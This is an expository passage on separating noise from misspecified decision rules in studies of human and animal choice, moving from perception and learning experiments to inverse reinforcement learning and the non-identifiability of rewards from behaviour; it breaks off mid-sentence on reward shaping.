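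The rats' lapses changed in the predicted directions. When Pisupati and colleagues changed the reward for the high-rate answer, lapses changed on high-rate trials but not on low-rate ones. If inattention had caused the lapses, they should have changed on both, because a rat that ignores the stimulus doesn't know which kind of trial it is on. Only three rats took part in each of the two reward tests. In another experiment, five rats sometimes received water for answering "low" on high-rate trials, and lapses rose only on those trials. When a light showed where the water was, the rats were almost perfect, so they weren't having trouble reaching the ports.

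A double-pass test would correctly find that exploratory choices are inconsistent. That inconsistency would not show that the rats were failing to carry out the best rule, since trying the less promising port is useful to an animal that is unsure of the rewards. It is uncertain how much of this behavior is exploration. Gupta and colleagues point out that their model also produces more apparent lapses when the senses are noisier. Pisupati and colleagues found that lapses depended on the outcome of the previous trial, so the two explanations may partly describe the same behavior.

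### Being wrong about one's own noise

An observer that is wrong about its own noise may still make the same choices it would make if it were right, like the card player who is wrong about how tightly the decks cluster.

Suppose an observer's internal estimate of a tilt, *x*, averages +1 for clockwise stimuli and −1 for counterclockwise ones, with bell-shaped noise of variance σ². The log odds in favor of "clockwise" are

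log odds = 2*x*/σ² + log(prior odds)

When both answers are equally likely beforehand, the cutoff for answering "clockwise" is *x* = 0, whatever the observer believes about σ². Suppose a cue makes it 75% likely that "clockwise" is correct. The cue adds log 3, or 1.10, to the log odds, so the cutoff should move to −0.55σ². If the true variance is 2, the cutoff should be −1.10, but an observer who thinks the variance is 1 will move it only to −0.55 and underuse the cue.

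Herce Castañón and colleagues used this idea in six experiments. People saw a ring of tilted patches for 150 milliseconds and judged whether the average tilt was clockwise or counterclockwise from horizontal. Some trials used faint patches, which made each tilt harder to see. Others used clear patches with widely varying tilts, which made the average harder to work out. In trials without a useful cue, each change reduced accuracy by about 12%, so an observer who knew their own limits would have treated the two conditions as equally difficult.

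| Experiment | What it added | Result when the tilts varied widely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cue to the likelier answer | People used the cue less than on the easiest trials |
| 2 | The same cue and a confidence rating | They were more confident than with faint patches and overestimated their accuracy |
| 3 | A chance to skip the judgment and be marked correct 75% of the time | They skipped less often than with faint patches |
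| 4 | A question about the contrast or the variety of tilts | They still used the cue less than with faint patches, even when they recognized that the tilts varied widely |
| 5 | Blocks in which the contrast or the variety of tilts stayed constant | They still used the cue no more than on the easiest trials |
| 6 | Rings of four patches as well as eight | Accuracy was about the same for both sizes, so people probably weren't looking at just a few patches |

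When the patches were faint, people in the first two experiments relied more on the cue, as they should. They didn't learn to do this when the tilts varied widely, even though they received feedback after each of well over a thousand trials.

Herce Castañón and colleagues compared three models. In the first, a person knows about all their own noise. In the second, the person can't distinguish the levels of variety, and in the third, the person ignores the noise from combining tilts. All three models had the same accuracy on trials without a cue, and the researchers estimated each person's noise from those trials. With no further parameters to adjust, the third model best predicted the cued choices, confidence ratings and skipped trials.

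The noise estimates came from accuracy, though, not from showing the same ring twice, so they could include the effects of a fixed mistake in averaging the tilts. Repeating the rings would help separate that mistake from noise, but it still wouldn't reveal the overconfidence on trials without a cue. To detect the overconfidence, an experimenter needs a response that depends on how reliable people think their evidence is, such as a confidence rating or a decision to skip.

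### Hidden causes and true randomness

An analyst who records arousal, earlier trials and confidence can explain more of a person's behavior. Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, gives mathematical reasons to doubt that whatever remains unexplained after enough recording must be random.

Werndl compares two ways to describe a series of observations. A *stochastic process* assigns a probability to each possible series. A deterministic system has a hidden state, a fixed rule that turns each state into the next, and a probability distribution over the states. Observations of it can still look random to an analyst who doesn't know the exact state. The two descriptions are *observationally equivalent* if they give the same predictions for everything the analyst can observe.

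Every stochastic process has an equivalent deterministic system. Suppose that before the experiment, someone filled in an endless tape for Nora, marking one trial in five at random as a slip. On each trial she reads the next entry and follows it. Her answers have exactly the same probabilities as before, but nothing random happens while she works. An analyst who can't see the tape can't discover it from her answers.

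Werndl also shows that many deterministic systems have an equivalent stochastic process. In a simple example, an observer starts with a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the observer says "bump" if the number is below one-half and "dent" otherwise, then doubles the number and drops any whole part. If every starting number is equally likely, the answers have the same probabilities as tosses of a fair coin. But they are the binary digits of the starting number in order, with "bump" for 0 and "dent" for 1. Someone who knew the starting number to within a thousandth could usually predict about the first ten answers, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand, but could say almost nothing about later ones.

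This system is *chaotic*, meaning that small differences in its state grow until they determine what happens. Beck and colleagues list chaotic activity in networks of neurons as one possible cause of internal noise, so some of the brain's apparent randomness may be deterministic.

Werndl's equivalence result covers many deterministic systems but not all, and the right stochastic description can depend on how finely the analyst observes the system. In the doubling example, suppose the analyst records the number's first two binary digits at each step instead of just the first. The second digit of each record is always the first digit of the next, so successive records no longer look like independent coin tosses. They form a *Markov process*, in which the probabilities for the next record depend only on the current one. *Deterministic Versus Indeterministic Descriptions*, a less technical companion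 paper, concludes that Markov processes of a certain kind are the most random descriptions that can replace deterministic ones at every level of accuracy. Finer measurements can therefore reveal more structure without showing that the underlying process is deterministic.

Resetting the hidden state would sometimes show whether inconsistent answers are random or depend on that state. For example, a program that generates "random" numbers will produce the same ones again if someone restarts it from the same internal state. Nobody can reset a person that way, and a double-pass test repeats only the stimulus.

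Repeatability still shows how well answers can be predicted from the stimulus alone, whether the simplified mouse answers at random, follows a tape or has a chaotic brain. Its answers to widely spaced right-side patches agree 58% of the time, so a model given only the stimulus can predict at most 70% of them. But if the mouse's states are as persistent as in the earlier example, a model also given its answer to a right-side patch on the previous trial can predict 98%.

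## Varying the stimuli and fitting flexible models

When an analyst can't repeat a stimulus exactly, because a week of polling can't be rerun or a shopper may remember which jam she chose last time, the analyst can look for patterns in the errors instead. If an observer applies a wrong rule, the errors depend on the stimulus, so some feature of the stimulus will predict them, whereas no feature will if noise is the only problem.

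A feature that predicts the errors is good evidence of a wrong rule. Failing to find one is weaker evidence of noise, because the analyst may have tried the wrong features.

### Recovering the weights from 200 weeks of polls

Suppose the analyst has 200 weeks of records, with both polls and the politician's final estimate for each week. A linear regression finds the weights that fit these records best:

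estimate = constant + *w*A × *d*A + *w*B × *d*B + leftover

The regression gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for the misinformed politician, with no residual error. For her careless rival, it gives weights close to 0.9 and 0.1, and the residuals have a standard deviation of about 2.07 points.

A politician could also have both problems. To find out whether someone with 2.07 points of internal noise is using the wrong weights as well, the analyst needs to know how precisely the regression measures them. When the polls vary independently, the standard error of each weight is

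standard error = noise / (√weeks × standard deviation of that poll)

Company A's figures have a standard deviation of 1.63 points and company B's 4.90, so the standard errors of their weights are about 0.09 and 0.03. The right and wrong weights differ by 0.4, which is more than four standard errors for A and about thirteen for B, so two hundred weeks are plenty to tell them apart.

Suppose each company asks 100 times as many people. The best weights are still 0.9 and 0.1, but the spread of both polls shrinks tenfold and the standard errors grow to about 0.9 and 0.3. A difference of 0.4 could then easily be chance. The analyst would need 20,000 weeks of data, or nearly 400 years, to get back to the original precision.

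### Stimuli that make the rules disagree

A wide range of stimuli doesn't always solve this problem. To tell two particular rules apart, the analyst needs stimuli for which they give different answers:

separation in standard errors = √weeks × typical gap between the rules / noise

Estimates using equal weights and the best weights differ by 0.4 times the disagreement between the polls. This difference is typically 2.07 points (root mean square), so 200 weeks of the original polls separate the two weightings by 14 standard errors. With the larger samples, the separation is only 1.4 standard errors.

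Suppose the samples stay large but the politician's true approval starts to swing, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Both polls now cover a wide range, but they rise and fall together, with a correlation above 0.99. The regression estimates the sum of the two weights with a standard error of only about 0.015, because a politician whose weights added up to 0.8 would visibly underreact to the swings. But each weight still has a standard error of 0.28, so the two rules are still only 1.4 standard errors apart.

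Choices outside the laboratory often have this problem. If expensive jam always comes in attractive jars, a shopper's purchases can't show whether she responds to the price or the jar.

An experimenter who can make up the stimuli has an easier job. Polls of 66% and 50%, for example, would lead to an estimate of 64.4% with the best weights and 58.0% with equal weights. That 6.4-point gap makes the one trial about as informative as ten ordinary weeks. However, someone who sees two polls 16 points apart may decide that one is faulty and ignore it. Extreme stimuli may therefore reveal a rule that the person doesn't normally use.

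### An interaction that looks like noise

Imagine a third politician who starts with the best weights and then makes an odd adjustment. Let *a* and *b* be the distances of the two polls from 60. Her estimate is

60 + 0.9*a* + 0.1*b* + 0.259*ab*

She estimates 64.9% when the polls are 62% and 65%, and 58.7% when they are 62% and 55%. She raises her estimate when both polls are on the same side of 60 and lowers it when they are on opposite sides, with no randomness in either adjustment.

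The polling errors are independent and average zero, so the product *ab* is uncorrelated with either *a* or *b*. A linear regression therefore gives weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. It leaves a scatter of 0.259 × 1.63 × 4.90, or 2.07 points, so it can't distinguish the politician from the careless rival.

Adding *ab* to the regression would make the scatter disappear, but the analyst has to think of it first. One clue is that the residuals have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. Another is that they spread out more in weeks when poll A is far from 60. An analyst might notice this with two polls, but with dozens of features, or a rule that depends on earlier trials, there are too many possible interactions to check one at a time.

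### Comparing a theory with a neural network

*Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) describes how modelers usually handle this problem by writing down a theory, finding where it fails, adding a mechanism and trying again. They can't easily tell when to stop, because the remaining variation could be natural randomness or the result of another missing mechanism. Dezfouli and colleagues therefore trained a *recurrent neural network* to predict people's choices. This kind of network retains information from earlier trials and can approximate a very wide range of rules without anyone specifying them in advance.

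To compare a theory with a network, an analyst can take the probability that each model gave to the choice the person actually made, and average the negative logarithm of that probability over many trials. Lower scores are better. With enough data, the score has two parts:

score = unpredictability of the choices + penalty for predicting the wrong probabilities

The penalty is never negative, so any model's expected score is an upper bound on the unpredictability of the choices, given the information the model receives.

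If a theory gives both Nora and Walter an 80% chance of being right on every photograph of the wall, it will score 0.50 for each of them. A network trained on enough of the photographs would also score about 0.50 for Nora, but close to zero for Walter, because it would learn that he is wrong whenever the nail's shadow shows that the lamp is low. The gap of about 0.50 between the theory and the network for Walter arises because the theory is misspecified. If the network were given only the labels "bump" and "dent" instead of the photographs, it would score 0.50 for both people.

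These comparisons need *held-out* data, meaning trials that weren't used to fit the model. Otherwise a flexible model can fit the noise. If the analyst adds 100 columns of random numbers to the regression on 200 weeks of the careless rival's polls, the scatter around the fitted values will fall from 2.07 points to about 1.4, which makes him look less noisy than he is. On new weeks, the typical error will rise to about 3 points, because the regression will apply chance patterns from the original data. The held-out error is still a valid but loose upper bound on his noise.

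Dezfouli and colleagues tested their approach on 101 people, of whom 34 had depression, 33 had bipolar disorder and 34 had neither. Participants pressed one of two buttons to win snacks, and the better button varied from block to block. According to a standard theory called *Q-learning*, people keep a running estimate of each button's value. A reward raises the estimate, so it should make people more likely to press the same button again. In the healthy and depressed groups, a reward made people less likely to do so, and no setting of the theory's parameters could reproduce that.

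A more general version of Q-learning could reproduce it, and so could a regression on past choices and rewards. The network still predicted held-out choices better than either model in all three groups. Both models matched the averages that the researchers checked but missed other patterns in the choices.

The network learned from other members of a group and then predicted the choices of someone it hadn't seen. A habit peculiar to that person could therefore look like noise. Fitting a separate network to each person avoids this, but gives each network far fewer trials to learn from.

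### Testing the method on simulated people

Ger and colleagues developed the comparison into a test for individuals. They first tried it on simulated agents, whose rules and noise they knew. The agents performed a *two-step task*. The agent first chooses A or B. Each choice leads to its usual pair of second-step options 70% of the time and to the other pair 30% of the time. The agent then chooses one option from that pair and may win a reward, with odds that drift over time.

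Ger and colleagues simulated 100 agents of each of three types. The *hybrid* agents combined planning, using the 70% and 30% odds, with a tendency to repeat rewarded choices. The *habit* agents repeated their earlier choices regardless of reward. The third type chose at random but favored one hand, and the strength of that preference differed between odd and even trials. Each agent completed three blocks of 200 trials. The researchers used one block to fit the network, another to decide when to stop training, and the third to test its predictions, rotating the blocks through these roles.

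They then imagined three laboratories that each knew only one of these theories and applied it to all 300 agents. If the network predicted an agent better than the theory did, the laboratory concluded that the agent was following some other rule. This conclusion was right 86% of the time. When a logistic regression on past trials replaced the network, accuracy was 70%. A laboratory that rejected its theory for every agent would be right 67% of the time, since two-thirds of the agents followed other rules.

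The 86% is probably optimistic, because Ger and colleagues trained the network on 200 other simulated agents of all three types before fitting it to individual agents. A real laboratory can't train its network on a rule that nobody there has thought of. Ger and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations cover only known models and that the method might work less well on tasks with more complicated rules.

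They also proposed a second measure of noise. As a network trains, its predictions on held-out data first improve, then get worse as it starts to learn accidental patterns. Training should stop at this turning point, which should come earlier when the data are noisier. In the simulations, noisier agents needed fewer rounds of training, with correlations between −0.62 and −0.74 depending on the type of agent. This measure can only rank people who completed the same number of trials, because the turning point also depends on the amount of data and the design of the network.

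### Noise and IQ in the two-step task

Ger and colleagues next applied the method to 54 people aged 14 to 24, who had done the two-step task in three sessions spread over about 18 months. The hybrid theory predicted the choices of people with lower IQ scores less well (the correlation between IQ and predictability was 0.28). Either these people's choices were noisier or the theory described them less accurately.

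If the theory described people with lower IQ scores less well, the network should have improved predictions more for them than for the others. Ger and colleagues first trained the network on 515 other people who had done the same task, then adjusted it to each of the 54. It predicted choices better than the theory did, but its advantage didn't differ reliably with IQ. Training also stopped earlier for people with below-median scores, after an average of 227 rounds compared with 333 for the others. They provisionally concluded that people with lower scores were mostly noisier, rather than less well described by the theory.

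The network predicted people's choices better overall, so the hybrid theory was missing something about people in general. Calculated from the published coefficients, the network's advantage is roughly 0.13 per choice on the logarithmic score, which means it typically gave people's actual choices a probability about 14% higher than the theory did.

The evidence that this advantage was unrelated to IQ is weaker. The link between IQ and predictability, estimated from the same coefficients, was about 30% weaker for the network than for the theory, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true difference could be zero or the network could remove most of the link. With only 54 people, the study can't rule out that misspecification explains a substantial part of the link.

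The long gaps between sessions are another problem. If someone changed strategy between sessions, a network trained on one session would predict the next one badly, and its training would probably stop early too. Both measures would then count the change of strategy as noise. Ger and colleagues mention such changes as a limitation.

The network's inputs were also limited to the first-stage choice, whether the person won a reward, and whether the first choice had led to its usual pair. They didn't include the second-stage choice, which the hybrid theory uses, so any part of a person's rule that depended on that choice could have looked like noise.

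Relaxing one of a theory's assumptions can show what the theory is missing. Most theories of learning assume that a person's parameters stay fixed. In *Harnessing the flexibility of neural networks to predict dynamic theoretical parameters*, Ger, Nachmani and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 2,000 simulated Q-learners whose parameters could change partway through the task, then used it to predict the choices of Dezfouli's 101 participants. It did better than Q-learning with fixed parameters, mostly for people with depression or bipolar disorder. But a network trained directly on human choices did better still. Changing parameters therefore explained some of what had looked like noise, but people also did things that the first network hadn't learned from its simulated Q-learners.

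### Combining several possible faults

A network can show that a theory is missing something, but not what is missing. Researchers can look for the fault with *factorial model comparison*, in which they list several possible faults and build a model for every combination of them. Testing one possibility at a time is risky because a model that includes only one can still fit errors caused by another.

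Acerbi and colleagues used this approach in a task where participants located a hidden target. They told participants that a row of 100 dots represented children in a courtyard, seen from above. One child had thrown a ball at the opposite wall, and the participant had to use the ball's landing position to work out which child threw it. Longer throws were less accurate. The arrangement of the dots changed on every trial and showed the prior for that trial, so participants didn't need to learn or remember it.

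The models could include noise in seeing the ball, noise in judging the arrangement of the children, and occasional lapses, each of which was either present or absent. There were also three ways to choose a position. The observer could pick the best position under the posterior, use posterior probability matching, or do something in between:

probability of choosing a position ∝ (posterior probability)^κ

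Suppose two possible positions have posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The observer picks the more likely one 70% of the time with κ = 1 (matching), 84% with κ = 2, and 99% with κ = 5. Combining the three ways of choosing with the three optional faults gave 24 models.

Acerbi and colleagues fitted all 24 models to about 1,200 trials from each of 24 people. The best model for most people combined noisy judgments of the prior, occasional lapses and the in-between way of choosing. Adding noise in seeing the ball was unnecessary. But the model had to include people's wrong beliefs about how far the balls strayed, because its predictions were much worse if people were assumed to know the true accuracy of the throws. People therefore seemed to be both noisy and misspecified.

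They also checked whether their smooth version of the prior caused the apparent noise in judging it. A model that replaced the noise with the exact positions of the dots made worse predictions.

The comparison could still have missed a wrong rule. Acerbi and colleagues point out that several processes would produce nearly the same κ. They looked for strategies that changed over time and found no strong sign of them. But a fixed rule that none of the 24 models could express would probably have made the choices look more random.

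Leaving one fault out of the models can also lead to the wrong conclusion about another. For example, people judge the tilt of a nearly vertical line more precisely than that of a slanted one. If an analyst's models ignore this, the model that fits best may be one in which precision varies randomly from trial to trial, even though precision actually depends entirely on the stimulus.

### Errors that depend on the particular sample

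In *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022) tried to separate noise from errors tied to particular stimuli in the choices of 198 people. Participants saw a sample of 2, 5 or 10 colored balls and said which of two jars it came from. In the hardest version, the "high" jar contained 20% rare-colored balls and the "low" jar contained 10%.

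The best rule adds up the evidence from each ball. A rare ball is twice as likely to come from the high jar, so it adds log 2, or 0.69. A common ball adds log(0.8/0.9), or −0.12. The best answer is "high" if the total is above zero. A simpler rule is to answer "high" whenever the sample contains a rare ball. The two rules usually agree, but not always:

| Sample | Total evidence for "high" | Best answer | Simple rule |
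|---|---|---|---|
| 5 balls, none rare | −0.59 | Low | Low |
| 10 balls, 1 rare | −0.37 | Low | High |
| 2 balls, none rare | −0.24 | Low | Low |
| 5 balls, 1 rare | 0.22 | High | High |

Under the simple rule, the answer goes from "low" to "high", back to "low" and then to "high" again as the evidence for "high" increases. A smooth S-shaped curve can't follow this pattern, so Eissa and colleagues fitted one to each person's answers. They treated a shallower curve as more "noise". They called the average distance between the curve and the person's rate of "high" answers the "variance", and intended it to capture errors that depend on particular samples.

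People whose answers fitted simple rules had high variance but little overall bias, while people who seemed to add up the evidence with the wrong weights or a wrong prior had low variance and a stronger bias toward the low jar. A single noise parameter would have hidden this difference.

The separation was imperfect, though. Noise and variance were correlated, and people who used simple rules also scored high on noise, because a poorly fitting curve tends to be shallow. Chance can also increase the variance measure, because each block had only 42 trials and some samples appeared just a few times. If someone answers "high" 70% of the time to a sample that appears three times, the observed rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. It will differ from 70% by 21 percentage points on average, even if the curve describes the person perfectly.

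The short blocks also made it hard to tell noise from a wrong weight. If a common ball has a weight of −1, the correct weight for a rare ball is about 5.9, but a person who undervalues rare balls might use 3. When a sample of five contains one rare ball and the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 2, someone using the correct weight will answer "high" 83% of the time, and someone using 3 will do so 31% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20, the rates are 54% and 48%, which are too close to tell apart in 42 trials.

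Eissa and colleagues dealt with this by using results from 20 pilot participants to guide the fitting. The resulting assumptions favored low noise and rare-ball weights at or below the correct value. They made the estimates more stable, but they also favored one of the main findings, that many people gave rare balls too little weight.

### Changing the type of stimulus

Beck and colleagues argue that wrong rules cause most variability, which leads to another test. If a rule works well for some stimuli and badly for others, the fitted noise should change with the type of stimulus, even if the observer's neural noise stays the same.

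The misinformed politician's fitted noise falls from 4.7 points when company B asks 25 people to 2.07 points when it asks 100 and zero when it asks 900. The careless rival's noise stays at 2.07 points in all three cases.

Two of the experiments with ellipses and cards fit this prediction. Fitted sensory noise rose when Stengård and van den Berg made the tilts overlap more and when Drugowitsch and colleagues added a third deck.

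But a change in fitted noise doesn't by itself show that a fixed wrong rule is responsible. In the card task, the third deck increased the repeatable and unrepeatable parts of people's errors by about the same proportion, so some of the extra noise was real. A better test is to repeat stimuli of each type and see whether the extra errors recur. When repeats are impossible, an analyst can fit a flexible model to each type separately and see how many of the extra errors the recorded features predict.

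## Why biases and rewards cannot be separated without assumptions

The misinformed politician's equal weights are a mistake only if she wants an accurate estimate. Suppose company B polls the town where she grew up, and she cares more about opinion there than about the overall figure. She may then intend to count its 100 respondents as heavily as company A's 900. An analyst who showed her the same polls twice, or fitted a neural network to 200 weeks of her estimates, would learn only that she uses equal weights.

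In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter decided what counted as a right answer and could assume that people were trying to give it. Outside the laboratory, the analyst often has to work out what people want from the same choices that may contain their errors.

### Inferring rewards from behavior

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, a numerical description of the agent's goal, and a computer searches for the behavior that earns the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward function from behavior. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000, but economists were already working on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and show that they arrived at very similar mathematics.

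Both fields describe an agent that is always in some *state*, *s*, which includes everything relevant about its situation. It takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on *s* and *a*. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions in every state.

An analyst who only wants to copy the agent needs just its policy, but the reward function helps predict what the agent will do when conditions change. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past sales can't show what a large cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated what Danish car buyers want and then simulated their choices under other taxes. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer which routes travelers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by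 16% to 24%.

These methods all require an assumption about how an agent's preferences lead to its actions. Usually the analyst assumes that the agent chooses the best action or follows the softmax choice rule. Suppose a driver takes a slow road every day because she has never heard of the bypass. An analyst who assumes she knows her options will conclude that she prefers the slow road, and observing another year of trips will make the analyst more confident in that conclusion.

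### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an analyst can infer about an agent's reward function from its behavior without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. They describe the agent as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward function and *p* is the *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The driver's planner includes her ignorance of the bypass and all her other beliefs, biases and limits. A pair is *compatible* with a policy π if *p*(*R*) = π, meaning that an agent with that planner and reward function would behave exactly as observed.

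Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. They prove this by picking a planner that produces the given policy whatever the reward function is. For example, a shopper who always buys the expensive jam may love it, hate it or not care, because for each of these preferences there is a planner that leads to the same purchases.

This matters to anyone acting on the shopper's behalf. Suppose a robot buys her jam, and each jar is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The robot's *regret* is how much less reward it earns for her than it could have. If it buys a jar worth −1 when the other was worth 1, its regret is 2, the worst possible. If it tosses a coin with the same jars, it earns 0 on average whichever one she prefers, so its average regret is 1. No other way of choosing guarantees a lower average regret.

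Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this bound in 2017, for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it here. Let *R* be the reward function with the largest gap, *M*, between the best and worst achievable totals. If the robot's policy falls short of the best total by *x*, it beats the worst total by *M* − *x*. Under the opposite reward function, −*R*, best and worst swap, so the same policy falls short by *M* − *x*. At least one of *x* and *M* − *x* must be half of *M* or more. An analyst who can't rule out any reward function therefore can't guarantee that the robot's regret will be less than half of the worst possible regret.

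That is a worst case. A robot that thought the shopper probably liked what she bought would usually do much better, but her purchases alone can't justify that belief.

### Five explanations of Walter

Armstrong and Mindermann name three pairs of planner and reward function that are compatible with any policy and easy to construct from it. They call these pairs *degenerate* because each puts all the information about the behavior into either the planner or the reward function. Reversing both halves of the true pair (*p*, *R*) gives a further pair, (−*p*, −*R*). Here −*R* is the opposite reward function and −*p* is a planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so the two reversals cancel out and the behavior stays the same.

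Walter, who sorts photographs as if light always came from above, shows how much these pairs disagree:

| Pair | What Walter wants | How he chooses | His mistakes in 100 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Correct answers | Gives the answer that would be correct if the lamp were high | 20 |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows his usual rule whatever he wants | 0 |
| Greedy | To call shapes with bright tops bumps and all others dents | Takes the action with the most immediate reward | 0 |
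| Anti-greedy | To avoid calling shapes with bright tops bumps or others dents | Takes the action with the least immediate reward | 100 |
| Negated | Wrong answers | Gives the answer that would be least rewarding if the lamp were high | 80 |

Every row predicts the same key for every photograph, including ones nobody has shown him, but the number of mistakes ranges from 0 to 100. In the last row, the 80 correct answers are failures, and he gives the 20 wrong answers only by lucky accident.

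### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Most of these explanations are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations, which is how scientists normally dismiss absurd ones that fit the data, doesn't help here.

The complexity of a pair here is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a program for Walter's true pair, a few more lines will run the planner on the reward function to get his policy, and a few more will wrap that policy in a planner that ignores rewards. The result is a program for the indifferent pair. The same method produces the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, and negating the planner and the reward function takes only a couple of minus signs.

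If the extra lines never add more than *c* bits, then each degenerate pair is within *c* bits of the simplest compatible pair, and the negated pair is within *c* bits of the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which the extra steps are short. The condition is necessary because someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, though common programming languages express these steps briefly.

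The theorem doesn't say that the degenerate pairs are simpler than the true one. A typical simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits longer gets about a millionth of the weight. If the true pair happened to be the shortest way to produce the behavior, the prior could still favor it heavily over the degenerate ones. To rule this out, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, that the true pair is well above the minimum. They label this claim a conjecture and give three arguments for it:

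- The true pair has to specify human biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include such differences.
- People disagree about what counts as irrational even when they agree about what someone did. Their judgments differ between cultures and individuals, and one person's judgment can change with the order of the questions. Choosing a pair means settling these disagreements, which takes information that isn't in the policy.
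- People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behavior to wants.

The first argument shows that the true pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. If human brains compute something like a planner applied to a reward function, the shortest program for human behavior might contain both, and their complexity would be no objection. The third argument is also weak, since physicists haven't finished finding the laws of nature either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide to them. The second argument is better, because two people could agree on everything a shopper will ever do and still disagree about whether she is irrational, and a shorter description of her behavior wouldn't settle that disagreement.

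The negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Engineers often describe a machine as minimizing a cost, while economists describe a person as maximizing a utility, and the two kinds of description are about equally long. The language might make one a few bits shorter, but that difference is not evidence of whether the person likes or dislikes the quantity in question.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favors the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero everywhere. Limiting only the planner's complexity favors the greedy pair. Requiring both to be equally complex still allows an agent that is indifferent in half of all states and greedy in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time. The indifferent pair still does well, because it runs as fast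 as the policy. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs do well if the planner can read the reward function's code.

### What unlimited observation leaves open

The theorems assume that the analyst already knows the agent's entire policy and exactly how the world responds to each action, so the analyst would learn nothing more by repeating stimuli, inventing new ones or training a larger network.

Changing the incentives doesn't separate biases from rewards either, because an offer of payment is part of the state. If Walter switches all his answers when someone pays him for wrong ones, he may want the money, or he may want to avoid it and be very bad at doing so.

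The noise question is different because the definition of internal noise doesn't depend on what the observer wants. If Nora gives different answers to the same photograph, her responses vary whether she is trying to be right, trying to be wrong or not trying at all. More data narrows the range of possible noise levels, but it can't narrow the range of possible reward functions unless the analyst restricts the planner.

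Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds a pair of tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money and be judging from the odds that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging from his confidence that he does. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, but under either explanation her call is sensible given what she believes.

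One way to learn what Alice wants is to watch her play a hand where she can see Bob's cards. If she folds whenever she is sure to win, she probably isn't trying to win money. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes that she acts sensibly once she knows the cards, and that she wants the same thing whether or not she can see them.

### An agent that picks A 80% of the time

The two questions often arise together. Suppose a shopper chooses between jams A and B on many occasions and takes A 80% of the time. When the choice is between B and C, she takes B 80% of the time. At least four explanations fit her choices between A and B:

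| Explanation | How much more she wants A than B | Agreement when the whole scene recurs | How often she takes A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax rule, β = 1 | 1.39 | 68% | 94% |
| Softmax rule, half as random (β = 2) | 0.69 | 68% | 94% |
| Always means to take the better jam but grabs the wrong jar 20% of the time | Any amount | 68% | 80% |
| Always takes the jar on the left, where A happens to be 80% of the time | Possibly nothing | 100% | Depends on the shelf |

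Researchers could distinguish the fixed rule about the left-hand jar from the other three explanations either by repeating the whole scene, including the shelf, or by recording which jar was on the left.

The third jam helps distinguish random slips from the softmax rule. Under the softmax rule, odds multiply. Her odds are 4 to 1 for A over B and 4 to 1 for B over C, so they should be 16 to 1 for A over C, which means she would choose A 94% of the time. Random slips occur at the same rate however much better one jam is, so if they explain her choices, she should choose A over C 80% of the time.

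That test assumes a jar is worth the same to her whichever jar stands beside it. Without this assumption, the softmax rule with β = 1 can fit any choice probabilities above zero, because the analyst can set the reward for each option to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. If she takes A over C only 80% of the time, the rewards in that pairing are −0.22 and −1.61, which again differ by 1.39.

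No choice data of this kind can separate the two softmax explanations, because the rule depends only on β multiplied by the difference in reward, and 1 × 1.39 and 2 × 0.69 are equal up to rounding. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this ambiguity harmless, because doubling every reward doesn't change which jam she prefers. It matters more when the analyst compares two people, since one who cares twice as much but has half the β will look identical to the other. The data also fit the reversed explanation, in which B's reward is higher by 1.39 and she chooses with β = −1, which makes worse options more likely.

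Even a correct softmax fit with a known β has more than one interpretation. Economists usually derive the softmax rule by assuming that people always take what they want most, but their wants shift from day to day in ways the analyst can't see. The usual derivation in machine learning assumes that the agent randomizes on purpose because it gets a bonus for being unpredictable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two versions produce exactly the same distribution of data. The rule could also describe mistakes.

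A robot that buys the shopper's jam would need to know which version is right. Suppose A has an average value of 1.39 and B an average value of 0, and the robot always buys A. If her choices of B are mistakes, she currently averages 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, so the robot improves her average by 0.28. If she chooses B on days when she prefers it, she currently averages log(4 + 1) = 1.61, so the robot makes her worse off by 0.22.

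### Reward shaping: what a known planner leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even when the analyst knows the planner. Suppose an agent follows the softmax rule with a known β, looks ahead correctly, and multiplies each reward by a known discount factor γ for every step it has to wait. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Then the agent will behave in exactly the same way if its reward function changes from *r* to

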